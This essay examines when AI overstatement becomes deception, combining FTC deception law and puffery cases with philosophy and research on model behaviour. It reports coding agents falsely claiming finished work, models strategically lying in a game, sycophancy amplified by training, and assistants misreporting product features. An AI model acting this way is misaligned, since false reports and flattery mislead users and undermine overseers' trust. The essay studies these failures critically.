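# When Overstatement by AI Systems Becomes Deception

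## What AI systems overstate, and the legal test for deception

An overstatement is a claim that goes beyond the facts or the speaker's evidence. Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. Chatbots and other AI systems built on them overstate when they praise weak work, present guesses as facts, or report unfinished jobs as finished. The companies that sell these systems also overstate, in advertisements and on product pages. Much of this is harmless because nobody takes it at face value. Overclaiming is overstatement that a listener is likely to believe and act on.

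In US law, "puffery" is vague or exaggerated praise that no reasonable buyer would rely on, and sellers are not liable for it. They are liable for deceptive practices, which include claims likely to mislead a reasonable buyer about something that matters to the purchase. Regulators and judges developed this distinction for labels, brochures and television spots, which a company writes once and shows to everybody. A chatbot's answer goes only to the person who asked for it, and no employee wrote or read it beforehand. Whether the distinction works for such answers depends a good deal on who makes the claim and what it exaggerates.

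### Claims about AI systems and claims by them

Statements *about* an AI system come from its seller, who can overstate what it does in marketing, as with any other product. In April 2025, Workado, a company that sells a tool for spotting AI-written text, settled a case over its marketing with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising. The company had claimed that it developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries (DiResta, 2025, *FTC Evaluating Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*). The FTC alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively.

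An AI system makes statements directly to its user, separate from any marketing about it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent, a system that carries out programming tasks over many steps, which merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the agent had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, not the one tied to the request that the user wanted updated, so the delivery was unfinished.

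An assistant sometimes describes itself, and its answer then serves as a product description. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures that people met when delegating tasks to AI, includes a user's complaint that an agent gave a false account of its ability to send email. A seller's promises also affect how much weight users put on each answer. The FTC (2026) relies on this link in a proposed policy statement about companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends.

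An AI assistant sometimes overstates the merits of a product, such as how much time an app saves, much as a salesperson would. It sometimes overstates its own certainty, giving a shaky forecast in the same tone as the boiling point of water. Researchers judge this by calibration, the match between how confident a speaker is and how often the speaker is right. An assistant may also overstate its abilities or the work it has done. Finally, it may overstate the user's merit, which is one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to praise or agree with users more than the facts warrant.

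Reports of finished work are easy to check because someone can compare them with the files. Of the unfaithful claims catalogued in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, 10.3% of the user reports concerned an agent that misstated its own actions, and another 3.1% concerned an agent that misstated its tools or capabilities. People post when something has gone wrong, so those shares don't measure how often agents misreport in general. Developers acknowledge the problem. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's system cards, which report test results, include scores for "false completion claims" by its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviors.

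### Training on human approval

Part of the explanation is how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides into two steps. First, people pick the better of two answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks by scoring each answer. Then developers adjust the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score measures approval, accuracy raises it only as far as the raters noticed accuracy and preferred it.

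Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this affects agreement with a user's mistaken belief. In the idealized version of the second step, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is how strongly training favors higher scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correcting answer, and $\beta$ is 1. Training raises the odds of agreement from 1:1 to about 2.7:1, so the model now agrees 73% of the time. With $\beta$ at 2, it agrees 88% of the time. A modest but consistent scoring advantage for agreement is therefore enough to make a model sycophantic, even if raters don't strongly prefer flattery. But if the model almost never endorses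 the false belief to begin with, training has very little agreement to amplify.

On average, raters favor pleasing answers only slightly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far each answer validated the user in three collections of human comparisons. They then calculated how much more often raters preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one, as a share of all comparisons. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a set that Anthropic gathered from paid crowdworkers and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. It was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for validation was often largest where the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate.

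The averages hide some worse results, though. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favored the less validating one by 2.3 points. Whether human feedback teaches models to flatter depends partly on whom a developer asks, about which conversations, and with what instructions, not only on people liking flattery.

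Training may also teach models to sound too confident. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over a hedged one that is accurate. The measurements in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) support a narrower version of this claim. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with an added expression of certainty 0.82, and statements with an expression of doubt −1.86. Human raters also showed no particular preference for emphatic certainty, but they marked down doubt. If that holds generally, training favors flat assertions, without "I'm absolutely sure" or "perhaps", and their wording gives readers no reason to be suspicious. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached numerical confidence scores to answers and found that every reward model it tested tended to prefer answers with high scores. Both sets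 of measurements come from models that are now old, so they are better evidence of how overconfidence can arise than of how strong it is in 2026.

### The three-part test

None of this makes an answer deceptive in law. The usual American starting point for that question is the FTC's (1983) *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter sent that October to the chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, over the dissent of two commissioners. It interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without defining them. The FTC drew three elements from decided cases, all of which a deception case needs.

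Deception requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, but the FTC does not have to find anyone who was actually misled. The representation can be implied rather than stated outright. For example, a Listerine label once put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line that mentioned colds and sore throats, and the FTC read the two together as a claim that the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds because it killed germs. A factual claim usually also implies that the seller has grounds for making it, which lawyers call substantiation. The FTC therefore considers the lack of a reasonable basis enough to make an objective advertising claim deceptive.

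The FTC then asks how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would interpret the statement. Sellers are not liable for unreasonable interpretations, so a bakery may sell "Danish pastry" made in Ohio even if a few people think it came from Denmark. But a practice counts as deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and a seller whose words have two reasonable meanings, one of them false, is liable for the false one. If a company markets a cure to the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary terminally ill person would respond. Puffery usually isn't deceptive under this test, because ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. The commissioners of 1983 had no reason to consider an audience of one person who has been talking to the speaker for an hour.

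Finally, the misleading statement must be material, meaning likely to affect what a consumer buys or does. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and so are claims that significantly involve health or safety. It generally presumes the same of claims about a product's central characteristics, such as what it does and what it costs. If a statement is material, the FTC needs no separate proof that somebody lost money, because it considers injury likely when people would have chosen differently without the deception.

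None of those three elements concerns the speaker's intentions. Common-law fraud requires that the speaker knew the statement was false, or made it without knowing whether it was true, and meant the listener to act on it. The FTC does not have to prove fraudulent intent or damage, as the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, confirmed in a case about advertisements for "free" TurboTax software. The court ruled against the FTC on a different point, holding that the agency must bring deceptive advertising claims in federal court and not before its in-house tribunal. Covington's *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026) notes that the ruling is binding only within that circuit. The ruling changes where the FTC can bring a case there but does not change the three elements.

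We can ask whether a language model's sentence is likely to mislead without first settling whether the model can intend anything. Evidence of intent can still help the FTC, which presumes that if a seller meant to convey a particular message, consumers could reasonably take it that way and it mattered to them. Such evidence will rarely exist for an answer that a model generates on the spot.

Several other bodies of law use similar tests:

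- The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets companies sue competitors over false or misleading statements of fact in advertising.
- State consumer protection statutes, many of them modeled on the FTC Act, mostly allow suits by consumers as well as by the state.
- Securities law forbids misleading investors about material facts, although its main antifraud rule does require intent or recklessness.
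- The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits practices that are likely to deceive the average consumer into a decision that he or she would not otherwise have made.

### Five sentences about a dog-grooming business

A user describes a plan for a dog-grooming business to an AI assistant and asks for its opinion. The reply contains these sentences:

- (A) "This is a brilliant plan."
- (B) "It will make a profit in its first year."
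- (C) "PawBook is the best booking app around."
- (D) "It cuts missed appointments by 40%."
- (E) "I have compared its prices with three rivals."

PawBook is an invented app, and the assistant made no comparison.

All five are statements by a system to its user, and together they cover everything assistants tend to inflate. (A) flatters the user. (B) is a forecast that leaves out "probably". (C) praises a product with a superlative and (D) does so with a percentage, and either could have come from an advertisement. (E) reports work that never happened. Their tone is nearly the same, so a user who reads the reply quickly gets no hint that one sentence deserves more trust than another.

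The five statements could cause quite different amounts of trouble. The user might smile at (A) and forget it, or might take it as the honest assessment they asked for and sign a lease. (C) would bother nobody on a billboard, but here it comes from an assistant the user went to for advice, two sentences before the assistant claims to have checked the competition. Which of the five are harmless, and does the answer change when they appear together?

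## Exaggeration, error, indifference to truth and deception

The FTC's three-part test starts from what a reasonable consumer is likely to believe. Philosophers usually start from what the speaker believed and was trying to do. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same sentence. The difference is greatest when the speaker is a language model, because people can't settle whether a model believes anything or tries to do anything.

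### From hyperbole to bullshit

Hyperbole is exaggeration that the speaker expects the listener to recognize. If an assistant tells a user who wants to become a dog groomer that "every dog in the county will be at your door", the user understands that they'll be busy and doesn't form a false belief. Puffery overlaps with hyperbole but is broader. "This is a brilliant plan" is vague praise, but some plans are brilliant, so the user can't tell from the sentence alone that they should discount it.

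In an honest error, the speaker says something false but believes it. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* gives the example of a shop chatbot that lists a phone's screen as 6.70 inches. The screen measures 6.50 inches, but the chatbot repeated a wrong label from its training data.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition of lying has four conditions: someone makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner lies when he invents a hiding place for his comrade to mislead his interrogators, even though the comrade happens to be there. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) gives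 an illustration in which a model picks option A in a game and then writes to the other player, "I've decided to choose B." This looks like a lie because the model's actual choice appears a few lines earlier in the same conversation, but that doesn't establish that the model meets the conditions about belief and intention.

A speaker can also mislead without saying anything false. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression, which differs from both making false statements and merely keeping quiet. For example, an AI model playing a financial adviser said, "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns." The sentence is true if the returns were strong, but the answer left out the high risks.

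In *On bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he is steering the listener away from it. A bullshitter doesn't care whether his words are true or false, and hides that indifference. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who talks about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance to come across as a patriot, not to change anyone's view of history. What he says may be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy and still be objectionable because of how it was made.

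A second shop chatbot in *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* comes close to this. A customer asks whether a sunscreen has SPF50+, and the chatbot says yes and falsely adds that it contains "exclusive nano-repair technology". The training data had little about the ingredients, so the model made up something that sounded right. Only the answer about the phone screen was based on any information, but a shopper could not tell the difference. Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever people have to talk about things they don't understand, and a chatbot that must always produce an answer is in roughly the same position.

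Frankfurt also counted advertising among the classic sources of bullshit, so bullshit overlaps with puffery. But whether a sentence is bullshit depends on the speaker's attitude, not on how buyers take it, which is the test for puffery. An indifferent speaker can produce harmless, exaggerated praise of a car or invent an ingredient that somebody pays for.

### Definitions of deception that fit a machine

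A lie can fail, but deception requires that someone ends up with a false belief. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to deceive is to cause such a belief intentionally, while knowing or believing that it is false. The philosopher Thomas Carson's looser version requires only that the deceiver does not believe it to be true. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her under Carson's version but not under the traditional one. This difference matters for chatbots because Carson's version covers bullshitters as well as liars, although both versions require an intention.

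Researchers who test AI systems have mostly either dropped intention from the definition of deception or redefined it as something they can observe. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) drops it, and says that a system deceives when it systematically produces false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. "Systematically" rules out the occasional mistake.

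Taylor and Bergen adapted a definition of deception from research on animals, in which a receiver takes a signal to mean something untrue and acts on it, and the sender benefits. For language models, the adapted definition has two conditions. The output must state the opposite of a fact available to the model from its training data or the conversation, and it must help carry out the model's instructions if a trusting, rational reader acts on it.

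Ward and colleagues kept intention in their definition of deception. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion and deception, Jones and Bergen (2024) place them among the researchers who define intent through a system's behavior or training. For example, if a model stops sending a false message when the message can no longer influence anybody, it was presumably sending the message to influence someone.

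These definitions treat sentence (E), the price comparison that never happened, differently. Under the definition from Park and colleagues, one conversation isn't enough evidence, because we would need to know whether the assistant regularly reports checks it never made and whether that habit comes from training on approval. Under Taylor and Bergen's check, the session record is enough to show that the claim is false, but whether it is deceptive depends on the instructions. If the operator told the assistant to sign people up for PawBook, the invented comparison helps it do that and so is deceptive. If the operator asked only for candid feedback on business plans, the comparison doesn't help the assistant follow its instructions and so isn't deceptive under this check, even if human raters rewarded such claims during training. A test based on intent would change the situation, perhaps by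 telling the assistant that the user has already bought PawBook, and see whether the assistant still makes the claim.

Taylor and Bergen ran something close to that last test. They had 18 models play a game in which one player's gain was the other's loss. The model chose an option and sent the other player a message in its own words, and then the other player chose. In one variant the other player had already chosen, which made a false message pointless. Eleven of the 18 models misstated their choice significantly more often when the message could still affect the other player's choice. These eleven also did so more often than in a version where nobody could win points. Compared with a cooperative game, only four models showed a clear difference. A reminder that lying is morally wrong stopped GPT-4 Turbo from misstating its choice, but Llama 3 70B continued to do so at fairly high rates.

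Many of these models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about assistants in 2026. Still, these models' false statements often depended on whether a falsehood was advantageous, which wouldn't be true of random errors.

Jones and Bergen point out that if we drop intention altogether and count every output that leaves someone with a false belief as deception, we lose the distinction between random falsehoods and strategic ones. They accept this broad definition, which covers the mislabeled phone screen, and reserve "strategic deception" for systems that can give the true answer but selectively give a false one when rewards or instructions favor it.

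Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also titled *AI Deception*, propose three signs that a falsehood has become strategic. The falsehood becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what people believe and do. A habit of making up citations because users reward it would qualify, but a single made-up citation that happens to impress a user would not. Their formal definition relies more on the system's beliefs than these signs do. It compares the listener's belief with that of the "signaler", so applying it requires working out what the model believes.

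### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to put a number on Frankfurt's idea. For each statement they recorded two things. One is $p$, the probability that the model assigns to the statement being true when they ask about it in a separate multiple-choice question. The other is $y$, the claim that the model made to the user: 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index measures how little the two have to do with each other:

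$$BI = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average value of $p$ among the statements the model claimed were true, and $\mu_0$ is the average among those it claimed were false. The standard deviation of $p$ is $\sigma_p$, and $q$ is the share of statements the model claimed were true. The result, $r$, is a correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a customer wants a certain feature, and the model's probabilities that four products have it are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. An assistant that says yes to the first two and no to the others has an $r$ of 0.99 and an index of 0.01. If it reverses every answer, $r$ becomes −0.99 but the index is still 0.01, because a consistent liar's answers track its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do. If it says yes to the products at 0.9 and 0.1 and no to the other two, $r$ is 0 and the index is 1. One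 unwarranted yes, to the product at 0.2, raises the honest assistant's index from 0.01 to 0.35. An assistant that says yes to everything is perhaps the purest case of indifference, but it has no index, because $r$ can't be calculated without some "no" answers.

The index doesn't show what kind of talk a model produces, so Liang and colleagues also had a language model label answers for four forms of bullshit. Their examples come from GPT-4o-mini:

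- Empty rhetoric is fluent language without substance: "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone."
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement: "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases."
- Paltering is the misleading use of true statements, as in the line about the fund's returns.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence: "Our drone delivery system enables significant reductions in delivery time."

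In their main experiment, a customer in a simulated shop could see the prices of three products but not their features, and asked the assistant which ones had a particular feature. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked it, or no information either way. The researchers ran 3,600 such scenarios on two small open models, before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

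| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, more than a quarter of its range. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had stopped reporting the information they had about the products, more than they had become confused about it. In one exchange, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant named the two vacuums that had one. After training, it recommended the cheapest vacuum, although it had no information about that vacuum's filter type, and praised it for being corded and bagless.

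After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, an increase of 48%. Over the same training, empty rhetoric rose by 39.8%, weasel words by 26.8%, unverified claims by 55.6% and paltering by 57.8%.

For puffery, the harm matters most. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each form reduced the value that evaluators got from their purchases, holding the other three constant. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after training. Unverified claims reduced value by 0.58 points before training and 0.53 after, a difference that could be due to chance. The reduction from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 points, which made it the most harmful of the four. Weasel words reduced value slightly before training and not at all afterwards.

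This fits the legal intuition behind puffery rather well. Vague praise barely changed people's choices, while statements with factual content, including true ones, led them to worse products. But these shoppers had a concrete requirement, and praise like "style and charm" could not answer a question about a filter. The dog groomer wants to know whether the plan is any good, and empty praise does answer that question.

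The experiment shows what strong pressure to please can do to two small models, but it doesn't show how the large companies' training affects theirs. Even the same kind of training had a much smaller effect outside the shop. On BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, the four forms rose by between 7.9% and 9.9%. Prompts telling models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests also raised unverified claims, by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step before answering raised its empty rhetoric by 20.9%.

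The labels are less reliable than they appear from the percentages. When ten people judged each answer, their agreement beyond chance was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was lowest for weasel words. The AI judge matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed. The labels therefore seem much more trustworthy for blatant examples than for subtle ones.

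The index also has problems for larger models, so the shop results are a better guide. Liang and colleagues report scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which would mean almost total indifference. But the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, give 0.52 and 0.87 under the paper's own formula, so at least one set of figures is wrong. The scenarios behind these scores also contained only unfavorable facts that the researchers had stated to the model. If a model believes nearly all of them, $p$ hardly varies, and the correlation isn't very informative.

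### Can something without intentions deceive?

Some people would reject the whole discussion of machine deception on principle. Their argument runs:

1. To deceive someone is to cause a false belief intentionally.
2. Intending something requires beliefs and goals.
3. A language model has no beliefs or goals.
4. Therefore a language model cannot deceive anyone.

The argument is valid, so an objector has to reject a premise. Philosophers disagree about premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several who accept that deception can be inadvertent, and many who hold that it must be intentional and use "mislead" for the unintentional cases. Biologists freely describe behavior as deceptive without requiring intention. Taylor and Bergen mention birds that feign injury and anglerfish that waggle a lure, behavior that evolution or conditioning can produce without any intent to deceive.

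Anyone who insists on premise 1 can say that the model misleads people rather than deceives them, but the change of word doesn't help the person with the wrong vacuum cleaner.

Premise 2 is hard to deny in ordinary speech, but much depends on what counts as a belief or a goal. Liang and colleagues use "effective" beliefs and intent to mean how a model represents the facts and which outcomes its behavior favors. On that reading, premise 2 is true and experiments can test premise 3.

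Park and colleagues dispute premise 3 by appealing to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. They cite CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play the alliance game *Diplomacy*. After a ten-minute outage, it told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. They argue that the simplest explanation is that CICERO was trying to win by gaining trust. In addition to a useful explanation, stricter functionalists require internal representations that have meaning and cause behavior. Other critics hold that models trained only on text manipulate words without meaning, or that they play roles without believing what they say in them. Park and colleagues reply that a system can still adopt a deceptive role, and that it matters whether it does.

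The experiments are evidence against the unqualified version of premise 3, but they don't refute it. In the shop, the trained models' statements to customers conflicted with their answers to direct questions, which is the kind of mismatch one would look for in a liar. But the "internal belief" in that comparison is itself a response to a question, so the researchers compared two outputs rather than an output and a mental state. Taylor and Bergen explicitly do not claim that their models have intentions.

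Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't exempt a chatbot's statements from consumer law, where the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. A company whose chatbot invents a sunscreen ingredient can't defend itself by saying the chatbot didn't intend to deceive. Even the honest error about the phone screen could count as deceptive.

Common-law fraud depends on what the speaker knew and intended, though it covers liars and also some of the people Frankfurt calls bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. If a model has no knowledge or purposes, a customer who sues for fraud has to show that a person had the required knowledge and intent, such as a manager who had read the test results and left the chatbot running.

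## How courts and regulators recognise puffery

A pizzeria owner who prefers the pizza across the street may still advertise "the best pizza in town". He states something he believes is false and hopes customers will believe it, which is close to the traditional definition of a lie. American courts won't hold him liable, because they classify the slogan as puffery. They have given several reasons for this, which sometimes lead to different results for the same words.

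### A smoke ball and a vacuum cleaner

During an influenza epidemic, an English company promised £100 to anyone who caught the disease after using its "carbolic smoke ball" three times a day for two weeks. One woman followed the instructions, caught influenza and sued for the money. The company argued that the promise was only a puff and too vague to enforce. The England and Wales Court of Appeal ruled for her in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* in December 1892. Lord Justice Lindley relied on a line in the advertisement saying that the company had deposited £1,000 with the Alliance Bank to show its sincerity. He could see no purpose in that line except to persuade readers that the promise was serious.

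The advertisement in Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co didn't state how long the protection would last. Lord Justice Lindley thought it lasted for a reasonable time after use, and Lord Justice Bowen thought it lasted only during use, but Mrs Carlill won on either reading. Bowen also held that the extravagance of the company's promise didn't excuse it, because people who make extravagant promises probably do so because it pays. The case concerned a promise of money rather than praise for a product, but Bowen's method of reading the advertisement as an ordinary member of the public would is still the usual one.

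The classic American explanation of why sellers may puff comes from Learned Hand, a district judge who wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *Vulcan Metals Co., Inc. v. Simmons Mfg. Co.* (1918). Simmons, a furniture maker, had sold its vacuum cleaner business, including the tools, patents and finished machines, for $75,000. The machines turned out to be nearly worthless, and the buyer sued over Simmons's praise of them. Hand wrote that there is some talk "which no sensible man takes seriously", and compared it to what campaign managers claim before an election. In his view, neither side usually believes a seller's stated opinions, and both sides know it. He accepted that such talk makes buyers more compliant, but thought it did so in a subtler way than by being believed. He also borrowed Oliver Wendell Holmes's practical argument that, without some protection for puffery, a disappointed buyer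 could turn the haggling before a sale into a guarantee.

Hand limited sellers' freedom to exaggerate. He distrusted the distinction between opinion and fact, because someone who states an opinion also asserts that he holds it, and that assertion can be false. Simmons was not liable for praising its machines because the buyer was taking over a business and had every opportunity to test them first. Hand wrote that the answer might be different between a manufacturer and an ordinary customer. He also did not protect Simmons's statement that it had never tried to sell the cleaners. Several of its western agents had tried and failed, mostly because the local water pressure was too low to create the vacuum. Hand thought a jury should consider the statement, because those attempts might well matter to a buyer.

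Many modern courts use a definition like the Fifth Circuit's in *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000). The court defined puffery as either a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on it, or a general claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to an opinion. It also quoted a leading textbook's definition, under which a seller may "lie his head off" if he says nothing specific.

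### Can anyone prove it false?

Judges often start by considering whether evidence could show a claim to be true or false. The Fifth Circuit treats a statement as factual if someone can check it this way. "Better pizza" is not a factual statement, because there is no scale for measuring "better", especially in taste.

The Eighth Circuit held in 2004 that "America's Favorite Pasta" was puffery because nobody could prove it false. The court saw no need for survey evidence, according to Schwimmer Legal's *8th circuit on americas favorite puffery* (2004). But a shopper could take "favorite" to mean "best-selling", a claim that sales figures would prove or disprove.

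In *Ledesma v. Hismile*, decided by a federal court in California in April 2026, buyers alleged that a company selling tooth-whitening products on social media exaggerated their effect with bright lighting, fake reviews and models whose teeth were already very white. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of false advertising claims against viral teeth whitener* (2025) describes advertisements in which somebody smears purple paint on a yellow rubber duck and wipes it off to reveal white underneath, then does the same with a serum on yellow teeth. Tushnet's *mix-and-match ad campaign actionable but “instant whitening” claims were mere puffery* (2026) reports that the court let the buyers challenge the campaign as a whole without identifying each video they had seen, because the company's TikTok account posted at least 15 a day. The court then dismissed the case because "instant" was a general,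 subjective claim. The judge asked when whitening would stop being instant, and pointed out that instant noodles and oatmeal take several minutes.

I don't think the noodles support that reasoning, because shoppers know roughly how long noodles take but rely on the seller to tell them how a whitening serum works. A word can also be false in clear cases without having a sharp boundary. If a serum takes a month to whiten teeth, or never does, "instant" is false whether or not five minutes would have counted. The FTC and a federal appeals court once disagreed over the slogan "Instant Tax Refund", but by the FTC's account they disagreed about whether any added wording could cure the deception. Tushnet also asks what happened to Hismile's claims of clinical proof, which are much easier to check than "instant".

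### Slogans and figures

The more specific a claim is, the less likely a court is to call it puffery. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed Co.* (1997), the Ninth Circuit considered two claims about a slow-growing lawn grass called Bonsai. One was the slogan "Less is More". The other was that Bonsai needed "50% less mowing", which the advertisement attributed to tests at the sellers' research farm. Competitors sued over both, and the trial judge dismissed both as puffery.

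The appeals court agreed with the trial judge about the slogan but not about the percentage, which was specific, measurable and supposedly based on tests. The judge had objected that the advertisement didn't name a competing grass, but the appeals court held that a claim can be false without naming a rival. It sent back for trial the question of whether Bonsai really needed half as much mowing.

The dispute over the sellers' other advertisements shows how a real test can fail to support a claim. The sellers had measured the grass only in the first spring after an autumn planting. Young Bonsai starts growing about a month later than similar grasses, so it produced fewer clippings. The competitors' expert analyzed six other tests and found no significant difference in clippings, with two exceptions that had causes other than growth rates. The advertisements disclosed when the measurements took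 place, but the court thought a jury could still read them as promising less mowing all year.

A reference to testing also changes what a competitor has to prove. If an advertisement relies on tests, the competitor can win by showing that those tests aren't reliable enough to establish the claim. Otherwise, the competitor has to prove that the claim is false. Sellers may also imply that they have tested a product without mentioning tests. The Ninth Circuit cited an earlier ruling on a product advertised as seven times more breathable, in which the judge found that the number itself gave the impression of independent testing.

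### How an opinion comes to imply facts

Papa John's adopted the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." in 1995, and Pizza Hut sued over it in 1998. The Fifth Circuit found each half of the slogan too vague to be a statement of fact, and saw no reason to treat the combination differently.

But Papa John's had also used the slogan at the end of advertisements about its sauce and dough. The advertisements said that it made its sauce from fresh-packed tomatoes, while its competitors used tomato paste, and that it made its dough with filtered water, while the "biggest chain" used "whatever comes out of the tap". This was a case of paltering. Pizza Hut accepted that these statements were true, but complained that the differences didn't affect the pizza. Its evidence showed that the two sauces had nearly the same consistency and water content by the time they reached the dough, and that people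 who said they preferred fresh dough couldn't distinguish it from frozen dough in taste tests.

The court concluded that advertisements comparing ingredients had given "better" a specific meaning in Papa John's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." A reasonable viewer of those advertisements would take the slogan to mean that Papa John's made better pizza because of its tomatoes, fresh dough and filtered water, which was a misleading statement of fact. The slogan was still puffery when it appeared on a pizza box. Only 31 of the 278 advertisements in the case made the misleading comparisons, and the court found no evidence that they had changed how people understood the slogan elsewhere.

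Pizza Hut still lost, because it couldn't show that the misleading message was material. In cases between competitors, courts assume that a literally false statement misled people. If the words are true and only the implication is false, the competitor needs evidence that the implication was likely to affect what consumers bought. Pizza Hut pointed to a study in which 48% of respondents believed that Papa John's had better ingredients than other national chains, but they might have formed that belief by eating the pizza. Pizza Hut also argued that Papa John's executives had intended to create this belief, but the court said that their intention didn't show what customers relied on. The FTC would have had an easier time, because it presumes materiality from such an intention.

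Packaging can have the same effect as the sauce advertisements. In 2025, a court in the federal district where Hismile was later decided considered fig bars sold as "wholesome". The buyer alleged that 14 of the product's 19 grams of sugar were added. Tushnet (2025) reports in *“wholesome” not puffery in context, court finds* that the package also displayed a heart, pictures of whole fruit and a whole-grain stamp, and that the court did not treat "wholesome" as puffery in that context. "Wholesome" does not seem easier to measure than "instant". The Hismile buyers had similarly argued that the demonstrations in the videos showed what "instant" meant, but the court in that case found the demonstrations too imprecise.

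An opinion can also imply facts even without surrounding context. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), which concerned a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells securities. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had included two opinions in its filing. Investors sued, alleging that the company was paying improper kickbacks to nursing homes, as Akin Gump's *High Court Announces New Standard for Opinion Statements* (2015) explains.

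In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court held that an opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact just because it later proves wrong. But according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), an opinion can still create liability if the company doesn't sincerely hold it, or if the company leaves out important facts about what it investigated or knew that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, an investor who reads "We believe our contracts are legal" would probably assume that someone qualified had looked at the contracts. If nobody had, the sentence could mislead even if the directors sincerely believed it.

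*Omnicare* applies to securities filings, but the FTC had reached a similar position on consumer claims in 1983. It generally doesn't bring cases over subjective claims about taste or appearance, or over opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. It can act against an opinion if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, if the speaker misrepresents their qualifications or the basis for the opinion, or if the listener reasonably takes it as an implied statement of fact.

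### Exaggeration that nobody could miss

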